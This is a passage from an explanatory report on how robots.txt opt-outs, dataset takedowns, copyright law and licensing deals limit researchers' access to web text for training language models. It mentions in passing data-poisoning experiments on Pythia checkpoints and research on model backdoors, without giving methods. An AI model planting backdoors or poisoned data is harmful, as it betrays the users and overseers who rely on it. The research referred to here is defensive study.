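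Zyte's asterisk figure is hard to reconcile with the other surveys. An asterisk rule also blocks search engines unless the site owner makes an exception, yet only 4.0% of the sites in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's survey block Google's search crawler, and only 1.2% of the publishers in IPTC's block Microsoft's. Exceptions for search engines may be common among very popular sites, or Zyte may define a blanket block more broadly. Zyte concedes that many of these rules may be older than the dispute over AI.

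| Source | Date | What the percentages are shares of | Closed to CCBot | Closed to at least one AI crawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | All tokens in C4 | 2 to 3% (estimate) | 5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from C4's largest domains | 13.3% | 28% |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | January 2025 | English tokens in FineWeb-Edu | 5% (estimate) | 8% |
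| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | The million most visited sites | 9.5% | Over 10% |
| IPTC | 2026 | 504 publishers | 41.3% | 49% |
| Zyte | September 2026 | 11,100 popular sites | 7.3% by name | 12.7% by name, 39.9% with asterisk rules |

The table can't show a trend, because no two rows use the same sample and method. The drop from 9.5% in 2025 to 7.3% in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that sites are reopening. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tracked robots.txt files over time, using the copies that Common Crawl saves with its snapshots, and found that blocking of AI crawlers kept growing between 2023 and 2025.

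### Why the percentages differ so much

Suppose the web consisted of 20 newspapers with a million tokens each and 800 small sites with 100,000 tokens each, for a total of 100 million tokens. Eight of the newspapers and 40 of the small sites block CCBot.

| What someone counts | Closed to CCBot | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| All sites | 48 | 820 | 6% |
| All tokens | 12 million | 100 million | 12% |

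All three percentages are correct. The share of sites is low because there are many small sites, and they rarely block crawlers. The share of tokens is twice as high because each newspaper has as much text as ten small sites.

If four more newspapers block only OpenAI, restricted sites supply 16 million tokens, or 16%, under the audit's definition, although Common Crawl loses access to nothing more. Filtering can also change the percentage without any change to a robots.txt file. If the makers of a corpus keep all the newspaper text but only a quarter of the text from small sites, 9 million of the remaining 40 million tokens, or 22.5%, come from sites that block CCBot.

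In the 2024 audit, 26.5% of the top 2,000 sites had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen sites. Restricted sites supplied only 5% of the tokens in C4 because small sites, which are restricted less often, together hold most of its text.

Estimates for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, also differ because they are based on different samples of pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of its tokens from before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to CCBot by August 2025, while the Apertus figures imply about 5%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages only from the million most visited sites, where blocking is more common, and they checked seven months later than Apertus did.

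The Apertus figure is the better starting point for estimating how much of a general English corpus a group would lose by honouring CCBot blocks. It was about 5% in January 2025, and the share has probably risen since. For a group that needs this year's journalism, IPTC's 41.3% is a better guide.

### Which kinds of text are closing fastest

News sites have closed fastest. In the 2024 audit, fully restricted sites supplied nearly 45% of the news text from the largest domains, up from 3% a year earlier. Forums and social media also contributed much of the increase in restrictions. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift towards the websites of organisations and online shops.

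Later surveys also found that news sites block AI crawlers more often than other kinds of sites do. According to Zyte, 64% of newspapers refuse at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 30% of entertainment sites and 2 to 3% of transport and logistics companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 14% of news and politics sites block GPTBot, as do 9% of education sites and 4% of shops. Half of the publishers in IPTC's sample block no AI crawlers, while about a quarter block more than 20.

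News outlets rated as accurate or politically neutral are more likely to block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%). These figures cover only GPTBot, so they show which outlets object to AI training, but not exactly what Common Crawl has lost.

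The corpora show signs of the same shift. The share of FineWeb that comes from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% in its 2020 text to 0.26% in its 2025 text. Blocking may be one cause, but the comparison starts three years before GPTBot appeared, and the web also changed in other ways during the period. The share of FineWeb that passes the filter for educational quality rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so the text has not become worse in general. A corpus can therefore lose careful reporting while staying as large and as educational as before. A researcher studying how models learn from public discussion of AI would notice the loss sooner than one who needs only a large amount of ordinary English.

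Forums may soon close to crawlers in a way that robots.txt surveys can't detect. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) cites an October 2026 TechCrunch report that Reddit is shifting to a logged-in experience. If visitors have to sign in to read posts, crawlers without accounts will lose access even if the site's robots.txt allows them. Dolma includes Reddit posts, so it could become harder to update.

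### Blocks that robots.txt does not show

Many websites use a company such as Cloudflare to speed up their pages and protect them from attacks. A request for a page reaches Cloudflare's servers first, and they can refuse it. Such a network block can stop a crawler that the site's robots.txt allows, and the owner may not realise that the two settings conflict.

Crawlers such as CCBot, which use their real names and published IP addresses, are much easier to block this way than scrapers that imitate ordinary browsers and keep changing their addresses.

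Research crawlers can be blocked even when no one has decided to exclude them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites joining its network, although owners can change the setting. The effect on a research crawler depends on how the network classifies it, and how to classify CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, is disputable. Common Crawl does not train language models, but many companies that train them use its archive. Zyte and IPTC list CCBot among AI crawlers, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti group it with search engines. An owner who blocks "AI crawlers" with a single setting lets the network company decide which crawlers that includes.

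The percentages above don't include these blocks. IPTC recommends firewall-level blocking to publishers but doesn't measure it, and robots.txt files don't show such blocking. Measuring it properly would require sending requests from CCBot's own IP addresses, which only Common Crawl can do. The surveys therefore give a minimum for how much of the web is closed to CCBot, and the true figure could be considerably higher.

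Cloudflare also offers a milder tool: site owners can add a line to robots.txt that begins with "Content-Signal" and answers yes or no for separate uses, such as search and AI training. A site can therefore let crawlers in and still object to training. According to Cloudflare, leaving out a use expresses no preference about it.

### The shared opt-out of October 2026

Owners who want to refuse particular crawlers in robots.txt have to know each one's name, and many get this wrong. In the 2024 audit, 4.5% of sites blocked names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, but not ClaudeBot, its actual crawler. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single rule against AI training. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already begun to build support for it. *Machine-Readable Training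 Preference Signal*, a draft by Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, specifies the rule.

The newspaper with the flood article could use the new rule like this:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

The first line gives a purpose where robots.txt normally has the name of a crawler. The other two lines work as usual, so the newspaper objects to training on anything except the pages under /about/. Kelley reused the existing format because crawlers can already read it. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software, for instance, discards any line of a type it doesn't recognise.

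Existing robots.txt rules don't carry over to the new system. Even a newspaper that already blocks every crawler with an asterisk has expressed no preference about training unless it adds the new group. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* advises site owners to keep their rules for individual crawlers, because the new group covers how companies use a page and doesn't stop crawlers from fetching it.

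Microsoft will honour the rule from 1 February 2027 and Google intends to do so in early 2027. OpenAI aims for "the coming months", and Anthropic hasn't given a date. The effects will also differ by company. Google will treat the rule as a block on Google-Extended unless the site already has separate instructions for that name. The block will keep the site's pages out of Gemini answers that draw on the web, as well as out of training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt* that in November Google applied the new rule to 41 AI crawlers, but not to Google-Extended, to keep them out of Google Maps.

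The rule doesn't force anyone to comply, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's support as a "voluntary effort". There is some reason to expect the four companies to keep their word, since tests cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt in 2025. But Meta has not committed to the new rule, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

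The rule isn't an internet standard either. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, has had a working group on AI preferences for nearly two years. Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit one. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the working group had already adopted two other drafts. One defines terms such as "AI training" and "search", and Kelley's draft borrows its definition of training. The group has made progress on both terms but still disagrees about how to define other uses of AI, such as answering a question with a page the model has just looked up.

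The other draft, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), adds a new kind of line to robots.txt, so an owner who objects to training would write "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". That draft had lapsed by August 2026, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*. IETF drafts expire after about six months unless someone renews them, so the lapse doesn't mean that the working group has rejected the draft. Cooper expects that Kelley's version could become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, because the largest search and AI companies have agreed to use it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that develops standards for publishers, objects that the companies backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it, and that training remains permitted unless a publisher says otherwise.

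### Training text that comes through Common Crawl

The companies have not promised to avoid text that other organisations collect. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with online publishers, called the rule "window dressing" partly for this reason. Abu-Fadel reports his point that the companies could still buy pages from outside scrapers or take them from Common Crawl.

If the newspaper adds the new group to its robots.txt but has no rule against CCBot, CCBot can still collect the flood article, and Common Crawl can publish it in the next snapshot. A company that honours the rule for pages from its own crawler would have to check the newspaper's robots.txt again before training on the Common Crawl copy, and none of the four has said that it will. The makers of an open corpus also have to choose whether to check. They can find many of the relevant files in Common Crawl's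 releases, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found valid robots.txt files for only about 409,000 of the million most visited sites in an average release.

The rule could help or hurt researchers. If owners used it instead of blocking CCBot, linguists and historians would regain access to their pages, and so would safety researchers who only need to search a corpus. But OpenAI says its current crawler controls will stay in place, and owners who distrust the companies have little reason to remove their existing blocks. If most owners just add the new rule, more of the text that CCBot can collect will come with an objection to training.

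The objection also applies to university groups, because the rule applies to all AI training and owners can't make an exception for research. If a team applied the new rule retroactively, as the Apertus team did with crawler blocks, and a site owner added it in 2027, the team would remove that site's pages from every snapshot back to 2013.

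## What happens when a dataset is withdrawn, and what does the law allow?

A team that honours opt-outs chooses which pages to remove from its corpus, but other researchers have lost a whole dataset within days because its publisher or host received a complaint. A copyright complaint usually ends the official download but leaves many private copies, and their holders must decide whether to keep using them. They don't have that choice if the dataset leads to illegal images.

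### Books3 and the Pile

Books3 contained the plain text of about 197,000 books, most of them in copyright. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released it in 2020 so that people outside the large companies would have something like the books OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The text came from a private site for pirated books. EleutherAI then included Books3 in the Pile, an 825-gibibyte corpus from 22 sources, where it made up about an eighth of the text.

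In the summer of 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other copyright owners, found its members' books in the dataset and sent a notice to The Eye, a volunteer-run archive that hosted the files. The Eye removed Books3, and the main download for the rest of the Pile disappeared too. No court had ordered this. US law shields a host from damages over files that others upload if it removes them promptly when a copyright owner complains, so hosts rarely check whether a researcher had a right to the text. A few months later a group of authors sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but later dropped the claims against EleutherAI.

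Copies of Books3 survived on file-sharing networks and on the computers of people who had downloaded it before it was withdrawn. Meta had already trained its first Llama model on it, and Anthropic had downloaded it in 2021. A company with lawyers and money could risk keeping its copy. A doctoral student starting in 2024 would have had to download pirated books from a file-sharing network, which few universities would approve.

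The withdrawal also made it harder to repeat experiments on Pythia, the family of models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same documents in the same order so that researchers could check what a model had been trained on by any point, but they need the documents to do this. A volunteer has published a version of the Pile without Books3 and four other disputed parts, but a model trained on it would not be a copy of Pythia. Research on Pythia has continued, and Souly and colleagues resumed training from a Pythia checkpoint for their poisoning experiments in 2025. This research now depends on unofficial or partial copies of the Pile. EleutherAI has since turned to openly licensed text for its new corpora.

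### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, was a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. It did not include the images, so users had to download them themselves. Stable Diffusion's developers trained their image generator on part of the list.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the addresses in LAION's dataset led to images of child sexual abuse. He had taken entries that LAION's own software rated as probably unsafe and compared the images with databases of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion entries, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists kept by child-protection organisations. It also gave other groups a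 way to remove the same entries from their own copies.

Old copies of the list still exist, but a group that used one to download the images again might also download abuse material, which is a crime to possess in most countries whatever the purpose. The cleaned list is a good substitute for most research, because the removed links amounted to only about 0.00004% of it. It is less suitable for exact replication, because there was no official copy for eight months, and websites kept deleting or moving the pictures during that time. Publishing links instead of content avoids much of the legal risk of copying, but two groups that download the dataset two years apart get different images.

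### The demand that Common Crawl delete its archive

A successful claim against Common Crawl would affect more datasets than the withdrawal of a single one, such as Books3 or LAION-5B, because FineWeb, Dolma, C4 and DCLM all come from Common Crawl.

Publishers' first complaints to Common Crawl concerned particular sites. The New York Times asked for removal in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance did so a year later. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, sent a letter with broader demands. According to PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl, the AI training data backdoor* (2026), it wanted prompt removal on request, a public statement that Common Crawl cannot authorise anyone to use the text, a warning on the opt-out list, and new terms of use that prohibit using the archive for AI. Those terms would make no exception for research, so they would prohibit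 safety experiments as well as commercial chatbots. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, joined the opt-out with this letter.

Digital Content Next (DCN) went further in June. Its lawyers told Common Crawl to immediately stop collecting, keeping or sharing members' protected content, and to remove what its datasets already held, Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. DCN's members include the Associated Press, The New York Times, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. The lawyers rejected the idea that owners should have to opt out. They were also examining whether Common Crawl had misled publishers, because it had sometimes confirmed that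 it was complying, then said after long delays that the technical work would cost too much.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, declined to comment on DCN's letter. He had answered similar accusations in November 2025, after The Atlantic reported that articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers were still in the archive. In that reply, Common Crawl denied lying to publishers and said it had never called the removals instantaneous or complete. Its lawyer had told the Danish group in December 2024 that about half of the content requested for removal was gone. Nobody can edit the archive files, so it is hard to see how this could be true unless "gone" meant missing from the search tools. A marketing agency's guide, Digital Applied (2026), reports that Common Crawl removed more than two million Dutch articles in November 2025, but doesn't specify whether this changed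 the files themselves.

The two sides also disagree about paywalls. Common Crawl says that its crawler, CCBot, doesn't log in to sites or evade restrictions. But some newspapers send the full article to every visitor and use a browser script to hide it from nonsubscribers. CCBot doesn't run such scripts, so it can store the full text without bypassing anything. Common Crawl can reasonably say that the server sent it the article, even though the publisher reasonably considers the article paywalled.

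Common Crawl has kept publishing since the letter. Its *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announces a snapshot about as large as August's. Anyone can still download the older snapshots.

If Common Crawl deleted the pages DCN wants removed, copies of existing corpora would remain on other servers, and researchers could still repeat experiments on C4 or DCLM. But they could no longer reprocess the original pages. Penedo and colleagues got better text for FineWeb by extracting it from Common Crawl's raw pages, and nobody could do the same for the deleted ones. Instructions for rebuilding a corpus from Common Crawl, which are sometimes published in place of the corpus itself, would also no longer produce the same result.

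### Do research archives supply commercial training?

Publishers accuse Common Crawl of "data laundering", by which they mean that a non-profit collects text in the name of research and companies then train on it without asking the owners. The record supports much of this. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on Common Crawl, and Google used C4 for the model behind its Bard assistant. According to the News/Media Alliance's reading of Common Crawl's 2024 tax filings, over 60% of donated money came from donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation gave more than half of that share. DCN adds that Common Crawl markets the archive to companies whose products compete with DCN's members.

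The News/Media Alliance also points to Common Crawl's terms of use, which require users who train AI on the archive to cover Common Crawl's losses if someone sues over copyright. The Alliance reads this as a tacit admission that such training is unlawful. That inference is weak, because organisations routinely ask for such promises against claims they expect to defeat. Still, if a publisher sues over a model that a university trained on the archive, the university may have to pay for Common Crawl's defence as well as its own.

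Common Crawl replies that donations from AI companies cover a small fraction of its operating needs and give donors no control over what it collects. This may be consistent with the 60% figure if reserves or other income pay for most of the work, but the two statements give very different impressions. Its stronger argument is that others use the archive too, which by its own count appears in more than 10,000 research papers, many of them unrelated to AI.

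The publishers are right that a research purpose doesn't limit who downloads the files. But deleting them wouldn't necessarily hurt the companies most. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers and have had years to store copies, while a university group has no comparable source. A remedy aimed at commercial training would have to separate companies from academic researchers, which a public download link can't do.

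### Why is sharing a corpus riskier than training on one?

Copyright includes several separate rights. In most countries, copying a work and distributing copies to the public are different acts, and a defence for the first does not necessarily cover the second. A group that downloads the newspaper's flood article, trains a model on it and keeps the file on its own server has made copies that nobody else reads. If the group publishes the corpus, anyone can read the article there without visiting the newspaper.

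US courts have given weight to whether a copy can substitute for the original. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine, partly because users saw only short snippets. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, a non-profit that lent out complete scans of books for free, which readers could use in place of the books themselves.

The possible damages are also larger for someone who publishes. A US court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a corpus with 100,000 separately registered works, the minimum would be $75 million. Courts must waive these awards for non-profit educational institutions, libraries and archives that had good reason to believe their use was fair, but the waiver is limited to infringement by making copies, with no mention of distribution.

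Plaintiffs have begun to pursue data distributors. In November 2026 The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that they accuse Brave of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data. Common Crawl and the makers of FineWeb give their data away, which should help their legal position, but in its letter DCN has already accused Common Crawl of infringing by creating and distributing its datasets.

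An open licence on a corpus doesn't remove this risk. Hugging Face released FineWeb under the Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone use and share the database if they credit the source. The licence covers whatever rights Hugging Face has in the selection and arrangement of the collection. Hugging Face can't license the flood article because it doesn't own the copyright in it. A researcher who relies on the licence still needs either the newspaper's permission or an exception in the law.

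### Fair use in the United States

The US has no specific exception for training or text mining. It has fair use, a general defence under which courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. The outcome depends on the facts of each case, so a group can't be sure of its position until someone sues.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the claims over the pirated copies. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and treats it as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.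 That goes too far, because Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was lawful. The case does give a non-profit reason to be careful about where its text comes from, and to avoid Books3, a dataset of pirated books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the company on training, because the authors who sued hadn't produced enough evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. But he expected that better evidence would often defeat a fair-use defence. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books by uploading parts of them to other users while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

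On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that copyright protects the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross had used material derived from them to build a legal search tool, and the court rejected its fair-use defence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

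Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches and whether it was right. Mills reads it as a rule that training isn't fair use when a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of copyright owners that chatbot developers should take it as a warning. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes at all. The ruling can also be read more narrowly, because the court called the matter an "ordinary copyright case" and Ross had trained a product that competed directly with Westlaw.

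A non-profit that trains a model to study backdoors doesn't compete with anyone, so the narrower reading would mostly not affect it. Mills's version would be a serious problem for it, because news publishers already sell training licences and a court could count every research group that doesn't buy one as a lost sale. The US Copyright Office was more encouraging in a May 2025 report, saying it expected non-commercial research to be fair use as long as the resulting model can't reproduce parts of the works. But all of these rulings and opinions concern training, and none decides whether a research group may publish a corpus.

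### Research exceptions in Europe, Britain and Japan

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, a term that covers any automated analysis of text, images or other data. Article 3 is for research organisations, such as universities and non-profit institutes, and for cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries. For scientific research, they may copy anything they can lawfully access, including pages free to read online. Copyright owners can't opt out, and contracts can't override the exception. An institute loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

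Article 4 lets anyone copy for any purpose, including commercial training, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, so an opt-out can have legal force here. For text on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable, and robots.txt is the method usually proposed. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model developers have also committed, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, to follow machine-readable preferences.

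*Kneschke v. LAION* tested both exceptions. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo site in 2021 to check whether it matched its caption. The site's terms prohibited automated downloading. The regional court in Hamburg dismissed the case in September 2024 under the research exception. It held that making a dataset counts as research, even though the dataset produces no findings by itself, and that companies' use of the free dataset did not by itself make LAION commercial. Kneschke had not shown that any company controlled LAION and got the data first. The publishers' laundering argument therefore failed in Hamburg, at least for a research body that offers its dataset to everyone on the same terms.

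The higher regional court upheld the result in December 2025. It held that the general exception applied as well, because a sentence in a website's terms did not count as machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Later courts may decide differently about newer downloads, since language models can now easily read terms of service.

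The LAION case gives makers of text corpora only limited help, because LAION copied the photograph and checked it but published only a link. A text corpus contains the texts themselves, and neither Article 3 nor Article 4 gives anyone the right to put them online for the public.

The model itself could also count as a copy. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that storing the lyrics in the models' parameters was copying not covered by the copyright exceptions. If other courts follow this ruling, a research group that releases a model will need to check what copyrighted text it can reproduce.

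Since 2014, Britain has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and contracts can't override this. Passing the copy to someone else without permission is an infringement. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, modelled on Article 4. It dropped this as its preferred option after protests from authors and musicians, so researchers still rely on the 2014 rule.

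Japan's law is the most permissive of these. Since 2019 its copyright act has allowed people to use a work for data analysis, commercially or not, provided that the purpose isn't to enjoy what the work expresses. The exception covers use by any means, so it can allow sharing a dataset for analysis as well as copying one. It doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. As more publishers sell training data, that limit may apply more often.

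| Law | Who may copy text for training | Can the owner opt out? | May they publish the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fair use | Anyone whose use a court would find fair | No fixed rule | Uncertain, and riskier than training |
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions | No | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | No |
| UK | Anyone doing non-commercial research | No | Not without permission |
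| Japan | Anyone analysing data | Generally not | Sometimes, if it is for analysis |

### Three researchers and one corpus

Suppose a US non-profit, a German university and a researcher without an employer each filter the same Common Crawl snapshot to remove passages about dangerous biology, and want to publish the filtered data. That data includes the flood article, and the newspaper has since opted out of AI training.

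The US non-profit has a good argument that filtering the text and training on it are fair use, especially if it sells nothing. Whether publishing the corpus is fair use is less certain. People download such files to train models and hardly ever to read the news, so the newspaper loses few readers, but the corpus contains whole articles word for word, and newspapers now sell the same text for training. The non-profit would probably publish, remove pages when owners complain, and hope that nobody sues. A university or library might escape statutory damages for the copying, but an independent research institute may not count as an educational institution.

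The German university has a stronger legal position until it wants to publish. It may copy the article despite the opt-out and keep it for research. German law also lets it share the corpus with a specific, limited group of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work. It must end this access when the project or the check is over. A named team in Zurich could therefore replicate the work, but the university can't offer the corpus for public download. It could instead publish its filter and a list of pointers into Common Crawl's files, so that others can rebuild the corpus. This works better than LAION's list of links because Common Crawl's files don't change, but the replication would then depend on Common Crawl winning its dispute with the publishers.

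Whether the unaffiliated researcher can keep the flood article depends on the country. Germany extends its research exception to individuals with no commercial purpose. Article 3 names only organisations and institutions, so in an EU country that follows its wording closely she would have to rely on Article 4 and remove the flood article. In Britain or Japan she could keep it for her own analysis. In the US she can make the same fair-use argument as the non-profit, but she has no legal department, and one letter from a publisher may be enough to make her take the corpus down. A host may also remove the corpus before she has read the letter.

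None of the three has a clear right to release a corpus the way Hugging Face released FineWeb and the Allen Institute released Dolma. Those corpora remain online because their makers accepted the legal risk and publishers have so far focused on AI companies and Common Crawl.

### Should research be exempt from opt-outs?

The IETF's working group on AI preferences has argued about this for more than a year. Its August 2025 draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary*, gave examples of who might disregard a preference, including an educational institution that wants its scholars to develop research tools. The September version still listed safety, scholarship and research among the reasons for disregarding a preference.

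IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a dispute over the examples. One participant wanted to keep them because universities and libraries avoid legal risk and might otherwise treat an opt-out as binding. Timid Robot Zehta of Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, wanted to turn them into formal exclusions. Zehta's *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (2026) proposed that non-profit research organisations could use material for analysis and research whatever the owner's preference, and that archives could do so if they kept the preference attached. Another participant strongly objected that a technical group has no mandate to write exceptions that resemble a licence. Those present settled on neutral wording that would neither appear to grant permission nor suggest that existing legal exceptions no longer apply.

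The current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), reflects that outcome, though the group hasn't reached consensus on it. The draft no longer includes the list of reasons. Whether and when to follow a preference is out of scope, and expressing one doesn't affect exceptions to copyright. The draft defines AI training as using material to change the learned parameters of a generative model, so an opt-out wouldn't cover a researcher who trains a classifier to detect dangerous text, but it would cover one who trains a small language model to see whether the classifier's filtering worked.

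Neutrality doesn't weaken a German university's legal position, since Article 3 doesn't recognise opt-outs. It matters more in the US, where an administrator has no statute to cite. The argument for keeping the list was that a sentence in an internet standard might change what a cautious university lawyer approves, even though it wouldn't change fair use. digitalmedusa, in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, complains more generally that the group overlooks the limitations of small and open-source developers. The group is unlikely to take up that wider debate. Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, told members on 25 November that the group is not the place for legal analysis or for debating market structure, and that the chairs will moderate sustained arguments about antitrust.

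Even a broad exemption would not give crawlers access to a site whose server blocks them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, worries about a second IETF project, which would let crawlers prove their identity cryptographically. The project is meant to protect sites from bots that overload them, but a site could also use it to admit only crawlers on an approved list and charge for a place on that list. This would exclude researchers and archivists who can't pay.

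Publishers can fairly object that if a broad exemption lets a non-profit ignore opt-outs and then post the corpus online, the opt-outs protect nobody, because every company can download it. It is unclear from Zehta's proposal whether "analysis and research" includes publishing the material. An exemption limited to use inside research organisations would meet the objection and be enough for a group that wants to train and compare its own models, but it wouldn't allow a fully open release like Olmo 3, which includes the training text.

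German law suggests a compromise in which approved researchers get conditional access to a shared corpus, much as hospitals share patient records for medical studies. Publishers would have less reason to fear commercial use, and two groups could train on exactly the same text. Someone would have to run the service and decide who counts as a researcher, and they would probably turn away people without an employer first.

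## Do licensing deals favour large companies over researchers?

Publishers are unlikely to give approved researchers free access to their text while AI companies are paying for it. The largest known deals cost tens of millions of dollars a year, far more than a university group can spend. But researchers lose less to these deals than one might expect from the prices, because the best-known sellers have sold the same text to several buyers, and a growing number of deals cover what a chatbot shows its users rather than the text used to train a model.

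### What publishers sell

A publisher can sell its archive, a live feed of new articles, or permission to crawl its site for a per-page fee. The archive matters most for pretraining because it holds decades of text. A live feed is used for retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up today's news and quotes it.

Many contracts cover both retrieval and training. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta may retrieve new articles from News Corp, the Journal's owner, and train on its archives. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announces access to current and archived articles, with permission to display them in answers and to "enhance its products". That last phrase could cover training, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

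Retrieval is becoming more important in licensing deals. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who has logged 99 deals, estimates in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that 40 to 50% of deals today emphasise training, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a deal can include training without emphasising it. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, also finds that deals commonly let chatbots consult articles when they answer questions. In November 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the Associated Press, its first paid deal with a news publisher. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, connects the deal to election night, which suggests that Anthropic wanted live news more than old articles.

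Few prices are public, and most of those come from press reports. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* puts Google's deal with Reddit at $60 million a year. Reddit's 2024 share prospectus gives terms of two to three years for its data contracts. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* covers both of News Corp's large contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Publishers Weekly reports a sale by Wiley, which publishes academic journals and textbooks. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) covers the newest deal.

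| Seller and buyer | Year | Reported price | Term | Other AI companies that bought from the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year | Two to three years | OpenAI |
| News Corp, OpenAI | 2024 | Over $250 million in total | Five years | Meta |
| The New York Times, Amazon | 2025 | $20 to 25 million a year | Several years | Google, in an earlier $100 million arrangement |
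| Wiley, unnamed technology company | 2025 | $18 million | Not public | At least two |
| News Corp, Meta | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years | OpenAI |
| Condé Nast, Meta | 2026 | Not public | Several years | OpenAI, Amazon |

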